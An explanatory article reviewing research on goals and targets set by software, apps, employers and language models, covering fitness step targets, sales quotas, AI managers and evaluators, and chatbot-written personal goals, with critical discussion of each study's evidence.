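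CalFit showed that a phone could set useful targets without a coach, but not that the modelling justified its added complexity, because nobody in the trial had a percentile target for comparison. The benefit was about the same as the 1,030 steps that Adams and colleagues had found with the simpler percentile rule. The modelling had done better in an earlier computer simulation, but simulated people respond however the programmers assume they will.

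Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, records the results and increasingly favours the actions that work. In the largest recent trial, the software chose messages rather than targets. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 7,711 Fitbit users. Each day the software picked one of six themes, such as planning or social opportunities, and sent a message in the morning or afternoon. After two months, people who got these messages walked 210 more steps a day than people who got no messages. After one month, they were also walking more than people who got random messages, but by the second month that difference was no longer statistically significant.

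The Google researchers set the software to maximise the percentage change in steps. An extra 500 steps count as a 25% gain for someone who usually walks 2,000, but only 10% for someone who walks 5,000. Software that learns from everyone's combined results will therefore give more weight to what works for the least active people.

More steps are also only a rough guide to better health. *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that recommends how a person's daily step counts should vary over a period to lower their risk of heart and metabolic disease. So far, the method has been compared with others only in simulations. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial, ADAPT, that will follow 150 cardiac rehabilitation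 patients for about 36 weeks and give roughly half of them activity suggestions personalised by reinforcement learning. None of these projects tests whether a target calculated by a model works better than a simple one.

### The people the trials leave out

CalFit's researchers sensibly excluded anyone with a history of an eating disorder, so the trial can't show how daily exercise targets affect people they might harm.

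Research on calorie targets has a similar gap. MyFitnessPal calculates a daily calorie target from details such as the user's weight and how much they want to lose. In a trial published in 2021, Samantha Hahn and colleagues recruited 200 female students at low risk of an eating disorder and randomly assigned them to track their food with the app for about a month or not to track it. They found no effect on eating disorder risk. In 2017, Cheri Levinson and colleagues surveyed 105 people who had an eating disorder. About three-quarters had used MyFitnessPal, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder.

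The survey can't show that the app caused harm, since people with eating disorders may seek out calorie counters. Still, it gives app developers a reason to ask users about eating disorders before setting a target, as the CalFit researchers did.

Averages can also hide people for whom a target doesn't work. *Effectiveness of intermittent cash incentives to increase step counts* gives results for each of 21 participants. Some people's steps rose along with their goals, but one participant's average fell from 5,129 steps a day to 4,631.

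### Points for the next task

The most valuable task on a to-do list is often unpleasant, and its benefits come much later. *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2020) describes software that gives each task points to make up for this. Users enter their goals, what each is worth to them, the tasks involved, how long each task should take and any deadlines. The software increases the time estimates by 39%, because people tend to underestimate how long work takes.

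It then uses reward shaping, a technique that researchers first developed for training AI systems. The basic formula is:

points for a task = value of the best plan after doing it − value of the best plan before doing it

Suppose a report is worth 100 to someone, needs four more hours of work, and is due in four hours. Each hour of work is unpleasant and counts as −10, while an hour of browsing the web is worth 5. The best plan is to work all four hours, which is worth 100 − 40 = 60. After one hour of work, the rest of the plan is worth 100 − 30 = 70, so that hour earns 70 − 60 = 10 points. After an hour of browsing, it is too late to finish the report, and the best remaining plan is three more hours of browsing, worth 15, so that hour earns 15 − 60 = −45 points.

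| Next hour | Immediate value | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the report | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Browse the web | +5 | −45 | −40 |

Points will get someone who thinks only about the next hour to work instead of browsing, provided they care about the points as much as the formula assumes. The software also rescales the points so that they add up to the value of the user's goals.

Finding the best plan gets harder as the task list grows. If each of thirty tasks can be either done or not done, there are more than a billion combinations. Stojcheski and colleagues group tasks by goal, so with five goals of six tasks each, the software has only 352 combinations to check.

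Scientific American describes an experiment with an earlier version of the tool, in which 120 people received a list of writing assignments. Of those who used the tool, 85% finished every task, compared with 56% of those who didn't. However, the researchers chose the assignments, and people's own lists are less tidy. Users may also misjudge what their goals are worth.

According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Digital Companions for Goal-Setting, Goal-Achievement, and Self-Improvement*, the mathematical framework can guarantee that points won't accidentally reward counterproductive behaviour. That guarantee depends on how good the information in the list is. Stojcheski and colleagues gave leisure a small value that they admit is arbitrary, so an evening with friends will count for very little unless the user enters it as a goal.

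### Sales quotas from a model of effort

A sales quota serves the employer, unlike to-do software, which serves the values its user enters. Misra and Nair worked with a large American contact lens maker that paid its salespeople partly by quota for their 2011 paper, *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2011), Nair explains that sellers who have already met a quota may postpone further sales, while those who can't reach it may save their effort for the next period.

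Misra and Nair used these habits to estimate how much each seller dislikes extra effort, which no company records. They used three years of data on 87 salespeople. If someone sells much more when a quota is within reach than when it isn't, the difference shows how strongly they respond to pay. The researchers then simulated how the same people would behave under other pay plans and looked for plans that would make the company more profit.

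The company adopted a new plan that dropped the quota and a cap on commission, and paid people for what they sold. Its revenue rose by 9%, or about $12 million a year. The 9% comes from comparing periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so other changes in the business may have contributed. But salespeople also changed their behaviour in the ways the model had predicted, which makes the result more convincing.

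Other companies may do better with targets. *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, which uses a similar model, reports that quarterly bonuses helped weaker salespeople keep pace with their annual quotas.

### When every success raises the target

The contact-lens company had another reason to drop its quotas, which was that it had based them partly on past sales. A target that rises after each success can soon get out of hand. Suppose an app starts someone at 6,000 steps and raises the target by 5% every time they meet it. After 14 successes the target is

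6,000 × 1.05¹⁴ ≈ 11,880

which is nearly double. After 20 successes it is about 15,900. If the app never lowers the target, it will keep rising until the person can't meet it, however fit they become.

Real apps use smaller increases and set limits. *Increasing Physical Activity via Provider Support and Engagement*, a trial plan for people with multiple sclerosis, raises the weekly goal by 3% if a patient met all of it and by 2% if they managed at least 75%. Below that the goal stays the same, and it can't exceed 10,000 steps a day. But a patient who starts with a goal equal to what they usually walk, and keeps walking the same amount, would meet the goal only once. It would then rise by 2% a week, even though they miss it each time, until it is more than a third above what they walk.

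Goals that rise quickly can produce gains that don't last. *Objectively measured daily steps as an outcome in a clinical trial* describes a trial in which 27 patients with kidney disease aimed each week for 10% more steps than the week before. They gained 2,132 steps a day in three months and lost 1,596 of them over the next three. The goals may have become too demanding, or the patients may have lost interest for other reasons.

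When pay depends on the target, the ratchet effect gives people a stronger reason to hold back. Suppose a seller who could sell 120 units gets a bonus for selling 100, and next year's quota will equal this year's sales. Selling 120 earns no more than selling 100, and it makes next year's bonus harder to get. In 2011, Jan Bouwens and Peter Kroos reported something similar at a retail company, where store managers who were doing well after three quarters of the year sold less in the fourth, which kept down their targets for the next year.

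Someone could hold back under a percentile rule too. A person who walks exactly 5,000 steps every day gets a target of 5,000 every day. In the 2013 trial, that person could have collected a dollar a day for about 170 days without walking any further. The participants clearly weren't all doing this, since their average rose by almost half. But several participants' step counts became steadier from day to day, which Adams and colleagues saw as a possible sign of habit. It could also mean that they stopped walking once they had earned their dollar.

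One way to limit the ratchet is to ask people before raising their targets. The app in *Personalized app-based coaching for improving physical activity in heart failure* adjusts each patient's goal every week based on how much they walked and whether they are willing to aim higher.

### Targets based on other people's results

Employers can also base the target on what other people achieve, so that one person's good month barely raises it. But if the target is the pace of the fastest quarter of workers, about three in four will miss it because of how it is defined.

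Suppose eight clerks process 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110 forms a day, and software sets the target at the lowest output among the fastest quarter. The fastest quarter is two people, so the target is 100 and the other six miss it. If everyone then works 20% faster, the recalculated target is 120 and the same six people miss it again. The clerks process more forms, but a manager who looked only at the share of people meeting the target would see no improvement.

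If the clerks are equally good and their results differ only by luck from week to week, each has a three-in-four chance of missing the target in any week and a 42% chance (0.75³) of missing it three weeks in a row. An employer who disciplined people after three straight misses would punish many of them for bad luck.

The percentile rule for steps also takes a value from a ranked list, but it ranks one person's days, so everyone can expect to meet their target on some days. A steady worker who is slower than the top quarter of workers may never meet theirs. There is also little evidence that such a target would motivate them, since most experiments with difficult goals used achievable ones. An employer could instead calculate the standard once from past results and keep it fixed, so that more people can reach it as they improve.

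## Does it matter who sets the goal, and whether it is a machine?

A clerk with a standard of 90 forms a day has to do the same work whether a manager picked the number, the clerks agreed on it together, or software calculated it, but may respond differently in each case. Psychologists argued about the first two cases for years before anyone had much reason to study the third.

### Telling and selling

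In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez got contradictory results. In Latham's experiments, people did about as well with assigned goals as with goals they had helped set. In Erez's, people who had discussed a goal were more committed to it and performed better. The two reviewed each other's studies and then designed new experiments together, with Edwin Locke as mediator. *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from SIOP, the professional society for work psychologists, describes how they did it.

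They first listed the differences that might explain the disagreement. Erez had used less important tasks, such as a scheduling simulation, and her participants discussed goals in groups of five or six, whereas Latham's talked to one supervisor or experimenter. Half of her participants had already set their own goals before she gave them new ones, which may have annoyed them. She worked in Israel and he in North America. Their experimenters also said different things to participants, which the published articles hadn't made clear. Latham's thanked people for taking part, named the company that wanted the work done and described the goal as difficult but attainable. Erez's told people what score to reach and how many minutes they had.

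In four joint experiments published in 1988, assigned goals worked as well as participative ones when the experimenter gave a reason for them, an approach psychologists call "tell and sell", but worse when the experimenter assigned them curtly. The other differences in procedure had little or no effect on performance, though some affected commitment. Both sides had agreed on the design beforehand, so neither could easily blame the method for an unwelcome result.

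A number on a watch or a warehouse scanner is closer to Erez's instructions than to Latham's because it comes without a reason. A developer could easily add a sentence of explanation. But in the 1988 study a person gave the reason, and people may find the same sentence less convincing when it comes from an app.

### Employers ask for more

Experiments on participation in goal-setting often give both groups equally hard goals. Outside the laboratory, whoever sets the goal also decides how hard it is, and an employer will probably choose a harder one than a worker would. In *Who Should Set the Goals*, Altan, Guney and Uler (2023) used a model and an experiment to study the effects of who sets the goal and how hard it is.

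In the model, a worker earns a fixed wage and chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1. Output is effort plus luck, which can add or subtract up to 1. The worker's satisfaction is

wage − *e*²/2 + *a* × output + *b* × *v*

Here *a* is how much the worker cares about the employer's reaction to the output, and *b* is how much the worker cares about the goal. If output exceeds the goal, *v* is the square root of the excess, and if output falls short, *v* is minus the square root of the shortfall.

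Because of diminishing sensitivity, extra effort matters most to a worker who expects to finish close to the goal. The employer therefore does best to set the goal at the output the worker can expect to produce. The worker would rather have a goal of zero, because any result looks better against a lower goal. If *a* and *b* are both 0.3, the worker's effort is 0.30 without a goal, 0.59 with a self-set goal and 0.60 with the employer's. In this example, having a goal roughly doubles effort, whoever sets it.

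The experiment, with 168 people at a Turkish university, produced nearly the opposite result. Half played workers and half played employers, and they changed partners in each of 14 rounds. Workers chose an effort of 0, 6, 12 or 18, and the computer added a random number between −18 and 18 to get the output. The goal could be any multiple of six from 0 to 36, and it did not affect anyone's pay.

| Who set the goal | Average goal | Average effort |
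|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 5.9 |
| The worker | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| The employer | 23.1 | 8.0 |

Workers set themselves higher goals than the model predicted, but those goals made no detectable difference to their effort. Altan and colleagues suggest that people already have an acceptable level of output in mind, so asking them to state it adds nothing. Effort was 2.6 higher when the employer set the goal. About 0.9 of that came from employers setting higher goals and 1.7 from the employer being the one who chose them, although the evidence for the 1.7 is weak (p = 0.08). Effort rose with the employer's goal up to 30 and fell when the goal was 36, which a worker could reach only with full effort and the best possible luck.

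However, the workers in this experiment picked an effort level from a table instead of doing a task, and paid for it out of their earnings. An effort of 6 cost the worker 1 lira and brought the employer 6 lira, so the experiment measures how generous people are to someone who has asked for something, as well as how they respond to a goal. Employers could also send an angry or happy emoji at the end of the round, and they reacted to a missed goal only if they had set it themselves. A person who gets a target from software may not feel pressure from such reactions.

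People may also get better at setting their own goals with practice. Fan, Gómez-Miñambres and Smithers (2019), in *Make It Too Difficult and I'll Give-Up*, had participants add up numbers for pay, with goals that alternated between assigned and self-set. One group got an easy assigned goal before a hard one, and another got the hard one first. Participants who had met an assigned goal did better afterwards when they set their own. This could be partly because more able people meet more goals anyway, but the researchers recommend starting people on assigned goals they can reach and then letting them choose, which a fitness app could also do.

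### Anxious or enthusiastic

Latham and Erez settled a question about performance, but people who perform equally well can feel quite different about it. In *Hot pursuit* (2020), David Welsh, Mike Baer and Hudson Sessions argue that psychologists had neglected those feelings. The three researchers expected high goals set by an organisation to make people anxious, because such goals seem threatening, and high goals people set for themselves to make them enthusiastic.

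They first tested this with police officers in two cities in the American Southwest. According to W. P. Carey Magazine's *The problems with employee performance goals*, 153 officers reported on their goals, enthusiasm, anxiety and burnout over several months, and 68 supervisors reported how much the officers did beyond their duties. The researchers then gave 132 undergraduates either an organisation-set or a self-set goal in a laboratory, and afterwards asked them to stay and help with the research. Both studies supported the theory. More anxious people were more exhausted, and exhausted people did less extra work.

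The police study alone couldn't show that the source of the goal was responsible, since officers presumably set themselves goals in the parts of the job they like. The laboratory experiment deals with that objection, although staying behind to help a researcher is a mild test of helpfulness. Together they suggest that a company could find assigned targets just as good for output and still lose some of the unrecorded work that targets already tend to crowd out. (A personal goal that a chatbot drafts is an odd mixture, because nobody imposes it but the user may not feel that it is their own.)

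### Faster when a barcode gives the orders

People in these experiments knew that another person had assigned the goal. In 2019, Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues tested how workers respond when they think an algorithm assigns their work. The experiment took place at a warehouse in the network of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes the set-up. Pickers walked around the shelves collecting goods from lists of about 20 items. For two weeks, 25 of them received each list from a manager, which implied that the manager had some say in it. Another 25 got theirs by scanning a barcode. An algorithm had made all the lists, and the two groups' lists were equally hard.

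The pickers who scanned the barcode were 17.9% more productive, or 15.6% after the researchers allowed for differences in the workers, the time of day and the workload. A goal had an effect of about the same size in the library experiment. The barcode group also thought the process was fairer, and the gain was largest among people who cared most about fairness. A worker who gets a long list from a manager may wonder whether a colleague got an easier one. A second field experiment had similar results.

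Fifty workers is a small sample, and the groups differed in more than their beliefs. One group dealt with a manager before every list and the other with a machine, which could affect a picker's pace for reasons unrelated to fairness. The pickers also had no target rate. They earned an hourly wage and got a new list whenever they finished one, so the experiment concerns who appears to hand out the work rather than who sets a goal.

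### Lower pay in Minecraft

In other experiments, software judges the work. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft. In each of three rounds, their 382 workers, who all already played the game, had ten minutes to make an iron pickaxe while a manager's character watched. The manager then rated them as a beginner, intermediate or advanced player, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents.

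Dong and colleagues randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager. The first was a skilled human player, and the second was a human who saw an AI system's recommendation. The third was that AI system alone, which applied rules about how quickly a player progressed towards the pickaxe. The fourth was a different AI system, which the researchers had trained on other people's ratings of gameplay videos.

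| Manager | Rated beginner | Rated intermediate | Rated advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| AI using rules | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| AI trained on ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |

Workers under the rule-based AI earned about 40% less than those under a human, but they didn't rate their treatment as less fair, and the researchers detected no drop in their motivation. Fairness ratings and motivation both fell under the other AI, which paid 60% less. Dong and colleagues attribute the first result to a muted emotional response. People with a human manager felt unfairly treated when they were rated below their own opinion of their skill, and fairly treated when they were rated above it. That difference was smaller with the rule-based AI, but the researchers did not find it to be smaller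 when a human delivered ratings based partly on the same AI's advice.

The ratings in the table suggest another explanation. The rule-based AI saved money by almost never rating anyone advanced, but it also rated fewer people beginners than the human managers did. Only 11% of its ratings left a worker with no pay, compared with 23% of the humans' ratings and 47% of the harsher AI's. People may accept missing a bonus more easily than being insulted and paid nothing. If so, they might also have accepted a human manager who rated nearly everyone intermediate.

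The result for motivation is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. On the same scale, motivation dropped by an estimated 0.07 under the rule-based AI, half the 0.14 drop under the harsher one, but the margin of error for the 0.07 estimate runs from a drop of 0.20 to a rise of 0.05. The experiment therefore can't rule out that both AI managers reduced motivation by the same amount.

### Volunteers who doubted the judge

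*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) found that people responded worse to AI evaluation when the work was harder to judge. The researchers recruited 1,491 American volunteers online to write a message encouraging people to donate to a food bank. They told some volunteers that a group of people would evaluate the message and others that an AI algorithm would. Under each type of evaluation, some volunteers could also earn money for a good rating. The researchers recorded how long the volunteers spent writing, without telling them.

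With human evaluators and no performance pay, volunteers wrote for an average of just under five minutes. Across all volunteers, AI evaluation made no clear difference without pay. With pay, it cut writing time by about 23 seconds, which was close to statistical significance. The effect was clearer among volunteers who cared less about the cause. They wrote for 36 to 40 seconds less (12% to 14%) when they expected an AI evaluator, whether or not they could earn money. Those who cared more wrote for just as long with either kind of evaluator.

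Abel and colleagues asked people how much the government should prioritise food shortages, on a scale from 0 to 100, and split them at the median score of 80, so many of the "less committed" half may still have cared quite a lot. Writing time is also a rough measure of effort, since an extra 162 seconds came with only a slightly better message.

Volunteers considered the AI less fair and less transparent than human evaluators, but above all less able to recognise a good message. People have little reason to polish their work if they think the judge can't tell good from bad. But this doubt accounted for only about a quarter of the reduction in writing time, so something else about AI evaluation must also have put people off. Telling one group that the AI would judge messages by how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable they were changed their beliefs about its criteria, but they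 spent no more time writing and didn't think any better of the evaluation.

### Orders to do something wrong

Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott reported four experiments in 2023, with 1,701 people in all, that compared how people respond to unethical instructions from AI and human supervisors. People were consistently less willing to follow the AI's instructions, partly because they saw the AI as having less of a mind.

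Advice seems to work differently from orders. In a 2024 paper, Margarita Leib and colleagues had people roll a die in private and report the result for money. People lied more after reading advice that encouraged lying, and it made no difference whether a person or an AI system had written it, even when they knew which. People who might otherwise behave well may feel less pressure from an order when a machine gives it. But bad advice gives people an excuse to do something that already benefits them, and that excuse may be just as useful from a machine as from a person.

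Neither finding is very reassuring about targets, because a target can lead people to cheat without anyone ordering them to. Wells Fargo's employees, who had sales targets to meet, didn't need an order to open fake accounts. People who would refuse an AI supervisor's order to lie might still lie to meet a target it set.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. *Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) compares two common methods. People who only imagine an AI manager tend to expect the worst, partly because they underestimate how well they would adapt and partly because most of what they have read about AI managers is negative. In a survey of 488 people in the UK, 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Studies of people who already have AI managers find more positive views, but those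 people may be afraid to complain, or the people who minded most may have already left.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 504 online workers took a personality test and could earn $1.30 if a manager judged that they had taken it seriously. Half expected the manager to be an algorithm and half expected a researcher. The two groups were equally conscientious and motivated, and considered the decisions equally fair. People say AI is bad at tasks like judging sincerity, so the type of task can't explain all the differences between experiments.

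It probably also matters whom the software replaces. For a warehouse picker, that may be a manager who plays favourites, so the change removes a source of suspicion. A volunteer who writes a moving appeal may be hoping to move the reader, and loses that reason to make an effort if software reads it instead.

None of these experiments gave people the same numerical target from a person and from a machine. Bai and colleagues changed who seemed to assign the work, Abel and colleagues changed who judged it, and the Minecraft researchers changed the judge, the ratings and the pay together. The step-count trials compared different targets, but not the same target from software and from a person.

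An experiment could vary both the difficulty of a goal and who is said to have set it. Suppose an insurer randomly gives its clerks a target of either 80 or 100 forms a day, and tells half of each group that their manager chose it and the other half that software calculated it. All the clerks get the same explanation, so that the effect of a curt explanation isn't mistaken for the effect of a machine setting the target.

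| | "Your manager chose this" | "Software calculated this" |
|---|---|---|
| 80 forms a day | Group A | Group B |
| 100 forms a day | Group C | Group D |

Comparing A with B, and C with D, shows whether the source matters when the number stays the same, while comparing A with C, and B with D, shows the effect of the harder target. If clerks accept 100 from software but resist it from a manager, the gap between C and D will be larger than the gap between A and B. The researchers would need to count properly checked forms and help given to colleagues as well as total output. They would also need to continue for months, because the novelty of a machine's target could wear off.

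### A fair target and a contented worker

The Minecraft result gives employers little reason to let software set harsher terms, even though the workers didn't seem to mind them. People judge fairness by what they can see. These workers couldn't talk to each other, and each had only one kind of manager. Someone who received 20 cents had no way of knowing that a human manager might have paid them 50, and had no earlier wage to compare it with.

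The same thing can happen with a target. Suppose software requires every warehouse picker to collect 100 items an hour. One picker works in aisles where each item takes 30 seconds and can collect 120. Another works where the goods are heavier and further apart, so each item takes 40 seconds and the picker can collect only 90. If both believe that the software treats everyone alike, both may say in a survey that the target is fair. The second picker will miss it every hour and may think the reason is their own slowness. An employer could find the problem by comparing times across aisles, but not by asking how satisfied people are.

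Complaints aren't proof of unfairness either. Abel and colleagues gave their standard AI evaluator the same scoring instructions as the human raters, but volunteers considered it less fair before it had scored anything. Good news improved people's opinion of the evaluation but didn't close the gap between AI and human evaluators. Surveys are still useful, since people who feel unfairly treated may work less or leave. But to find out whether a target is fair, an employer has to check whether people can reach it while doing the job properly, and whether it allows for differences in their work that they can't control.

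Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can handle personal data correctly, as privacy law requires, and still impose unreasonable targets.

### Asking the people who do the work

Workers often know things that the records leave out, such as which aisles are slow. The clearest attempt to test whether consulting them improves a system is *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, a paper by Anna Milanez for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It describes an experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system in three German manufacturing firms. Changes to the simulation affected both the firm's productivity and the quality of workers' jobs. Workers, managers and members of the works council, a committee that employees elect to represent them, discussed how to design the system.

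The managers and workers agreed on a design they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. That is encouraging, because they might easily have wanted incompatible systems. But Aloisi and De Stefano overstate the result when they write that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality." The participants judged in a simulation that it would, and nobody measured output or exhaustion on a real production line afterwards. German firms with works councils are also used to this kind of discussion, so a company without a works council might find agreement harder to reach.

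Latham and Erez found that assigned goals can work as well as goals people help to set, but there is still reason to consult people, because they can contribute more than a number. In 1994 Latham, Dawn Winters and Locke separated two kinds of participation and found that helping to choose the goal didn't improve performance, while helping to work out how to do the task did. Consulting people about software may similarly help by bringing in information that the designers lack. If so, talking with them about what the scanner fails to record would achieve more than a vote on whether the target should be 90 or 100.

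Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it. They want collective bargaining to cover both whether to introduce a system and how to design it. Workers' legal rights to consultation vary. There is little evidence on which arrangement works better. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, which introduces a research project on German works councils, describes the role of workers' voice in companies' adoption of AI as "largely unstudied."

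## What happens when a chatbot writes a person's goals?

An employee may accept someone else's target because the job requires it. Nobody enforces a personal goal, so it matters more whether people want the goals a chatbot writes for them.

### Tidy the garage first

Researchers found problems with AI-suggested goals before language models were in wide use. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, built an assistant on the software that gives points to tasks on a to-do list. Users named their most important life goal, which counted as 100%, then added at least four others and rated each against it. They also split the goals into milestones and estimated the hours. The software then recommended the goal whose best milestone earned the most points per hour.

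In an experiment with 259 people, one group got these recommendations and a second got a random pick from their own lists. A third group named their most important goal for the coming week without using software. People rated the software's picks as less useful and less interesting than the random ones. Their median motivation to pursue the software's picks was 6.3 out of 10, about the same as for random picks (6) but lower than for self-chosen goals (8). They planned to spend a median of two hours on the software's pick in the next week, compared with eight hours for a self-chosen goal.

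Lieder and colleagues blame the software's use of points per hour. Suppose someone values writing a novel at 100 points and expects it to take 1,000 hours, and values tidying the garage at 2 points and expects it to take four. The novel scores 0.1 points an hour and the garage scores 0.5, so the software recommends the garage. The rating scale may have made this worse, because it ran from 1% to 100% and nobody could rate the novel as a thousand times as important as the garage.

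The researchers also suspect that people prefer goals they choose for themselves, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. Someone who lists five goals and is given one of them at random will usually get one that isn't their favourite, whoever assigns it. Small goals also take fewer hours, which could explain much of the gap between two hours and eight.

### Better wording, less commitment

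The 2022 assistant only picked from goals that its users had already written. In early 2026, Chi and colleagues tested what happens when a language model writes the goals. They recruited 470 American adults who hadn't yet set New Year's resolutions and asked each to write at least 100 words about the past year, including what had felt rewarding or frustrating.

The researchers then randomly split people into two groups. People in one group read a short explanation of SMART goals and each wrote three of their own, with pasting disabled so that they couldn't use a chatbot. In the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three goals for each person based on their reflection, and the person had to copy them out word for word.

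The model's big lead on the SMART criteria (4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.70) came from an AI judge, but human raters who scored 90 of the goals found a similar gap. Even so, people felt much less attached to the model's goals:

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Own goals | Model's goals | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
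| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of success | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |

People considered the model's goals easier but were less confident of reaching them. The researchers had expected people to be at least as confident, because the goals were clearer.

Two weeks later, 332 people answered a second survey. Of those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those with the model's goals. People who wrote their own goals also remembered them more accurately, although the model's goals contained more numbers and deadlines, which might have made them easier to remember.

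Ownership scores varied widely among people whose goals the model wrote, with a standard deviation of 1.90, more than twice the 0.86 among people who wrote their own. Some evidently accepted the model's goals readily, while others hardly felt the goals were theirs.

The average loss of ownership was also unusually large. Chi and colleagues cite earlier research on AI ghostwriting that found a d of only about 0.21. People may care more about who writes their goals than who writes their other texts, or the procedure may have put them off because they couldn't edit the goals or reject any that missed the point. The researchers argue that copying the goals out should, if anything, have increased ownership because it took effort, but it might also have felt like a punishment.

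The measure of action has weaknesses too. People only had to say whether they had taken at least one concrete step towards each goal. Those who wrote their own goals could choose something they had already started, and it is easier to claim a step towards a vague goal. The researchers also told the model to make its three goals clearly different, whereas people could write three related ones. One trip to the gym might then count towards two goals. These differences could account for some of the 26-point gap, though probably not all of it. Since everyone had goals, the experiment can't show whether the model's goals were better than none.

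### What ownership explains

To find out why commitment fell, Chi and colleagues used mediation analysis, which divides the difference in commitment between two groups into a part that runs through a third factor, here ownership, and a part that doesn't. The method requires estimates of how much ownership differs between the groups and how much commitment rises with ownership among people whose goals came from the same source.

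People with the model's goals scored 2.03 points lower on ownership. The published results imply that each point of ownership went with about 0.64 points of commitment. The part of the gap that runs through ownership is therefore

2.03 × 0.64 ≈ 1.3

Ownership accounts for roughly 85% of the 1.52-point gap in commitment. Across commitment, importance and confidence, the share ranged from 84% to 108%. A share above 100% means that people with the model's goals would have scored slightly higher than the other group if both had felt equal ownership. The SMART scores didn't explain any of these three gaps.

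That result is less conclusive than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned who wrote the goals, but they couldn't assign how much people felt the goals were their own. They also measured that feeling in the same session as commitment and importance, with rather similar questions. Someone who agrees that these are "my goals" will probably also agree that each one "reflects what I truly want".

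Ownership explained less of what people did later, which is a better test. It accounted for 32% of the gap in action, with a margin of error that extended almost to zero. Chi and colleagues measured ownership before anyone could act, so acting on the goals can't have created the earlier feeling of ownership. They call the direction of cause unambiguous, but a goal that suits someone is likely both to feel like theirs and to get done, so a poor fit could explain both the weaker ownership and the reduced action. The model may have had little more than 100 words about a person's year, and it could easily have proposed something they had no interest in.

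People low in self-efficacy, meaning general confidence that they can do what they set out to do, lost more ownership of their goals. That loss of ownership lowered commitment by 1.57 points among people one standard deviation below the average in self-efficacy, and by 1.01 points even among people one standard deviation above it. The researchers infer from earlier research that people with low self-efficacy are probably the most likely to ask AI for help with their goals. The experiment didn't test this, because participants didn't choose whether to get help.

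Chi and colleagues also argue that goal-setting theory implicitly assumed that people set their own goals. That is hard to reconcile with the theory's many experiments in which assigned goals worked. A simpler explanation is that the model's goals came without reasons, as did those from the curt experimenters in Latham and Erez's studies.

### Suggestions and feedback

A chatbot can also help people improve goals they chose themselves. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from December 2024 that tested which kind of help works. Each of 543 people in the UK used one of five chatbots on their phones to set a goal, such as running a marathon or learning Python. They also made an if-then plan, which ties an action to a cue (for example, "If it's Tuesday and I've finished breakfast, I'll go for a run").

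The plain control explained what makes a good goal and a good plan, then let people type. The guidance chatbot took them through the process with a fixed script and no language model. A third chatbot added suggestions from GPT-4o, with three examples at each step to suit the person's goal. A fourth gave feedback instead. If someone left out a deadline, it asked for one and didn't move on until they supplied it. The fifth combined all three kinds of help.

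| Chatbot | Goal specificity (0–4) | Plan quality (0–4) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain control | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Suggestions added nothing to guidance, perhaps because people could read three good examples and still type something vague. Feedback prevented this and produced the biggest improvement. The fixed script accounted for about half of the improvement in plans from the plain control to the feedback chatbot, and developers could have built it long before ChatGPT.

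But people who used the plain control had the strongest intention to act, about half a standard deviation above people who got all three kinds of help. This was an exploratory result from a single question. Commitment was also highest with the plain control, but that finding is less firm because the paper reports two different sizes for the gap. The averages differ by 0.26 on a five-point scale, while the mediation analysis puts the difference at 0.10, which is not statistically significant.

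### A more realistic view of the effort?

Schimpf and colleagues suggest that lower commitment might not be a bad thing. Someone who says "I want to run a marathon" may not have thought about training on dark winter mornings. Once a chatbot has made them choose a date and a training plan, they may see how much work the goal will take and become less committed for good reasons. It would be better for them to learn this in a ten-minute chat than after they have bought running shoes.

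The ratings don't support this explanation very well, though it is plausible. If the chatbots had made people more aware of the effort, we would expect them to rate their goals as harder or less attainable than people with the plain control did, but they rated them as no harder and equally attainable. In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, people considered the model's goals easier than their own and were still less committed to them.

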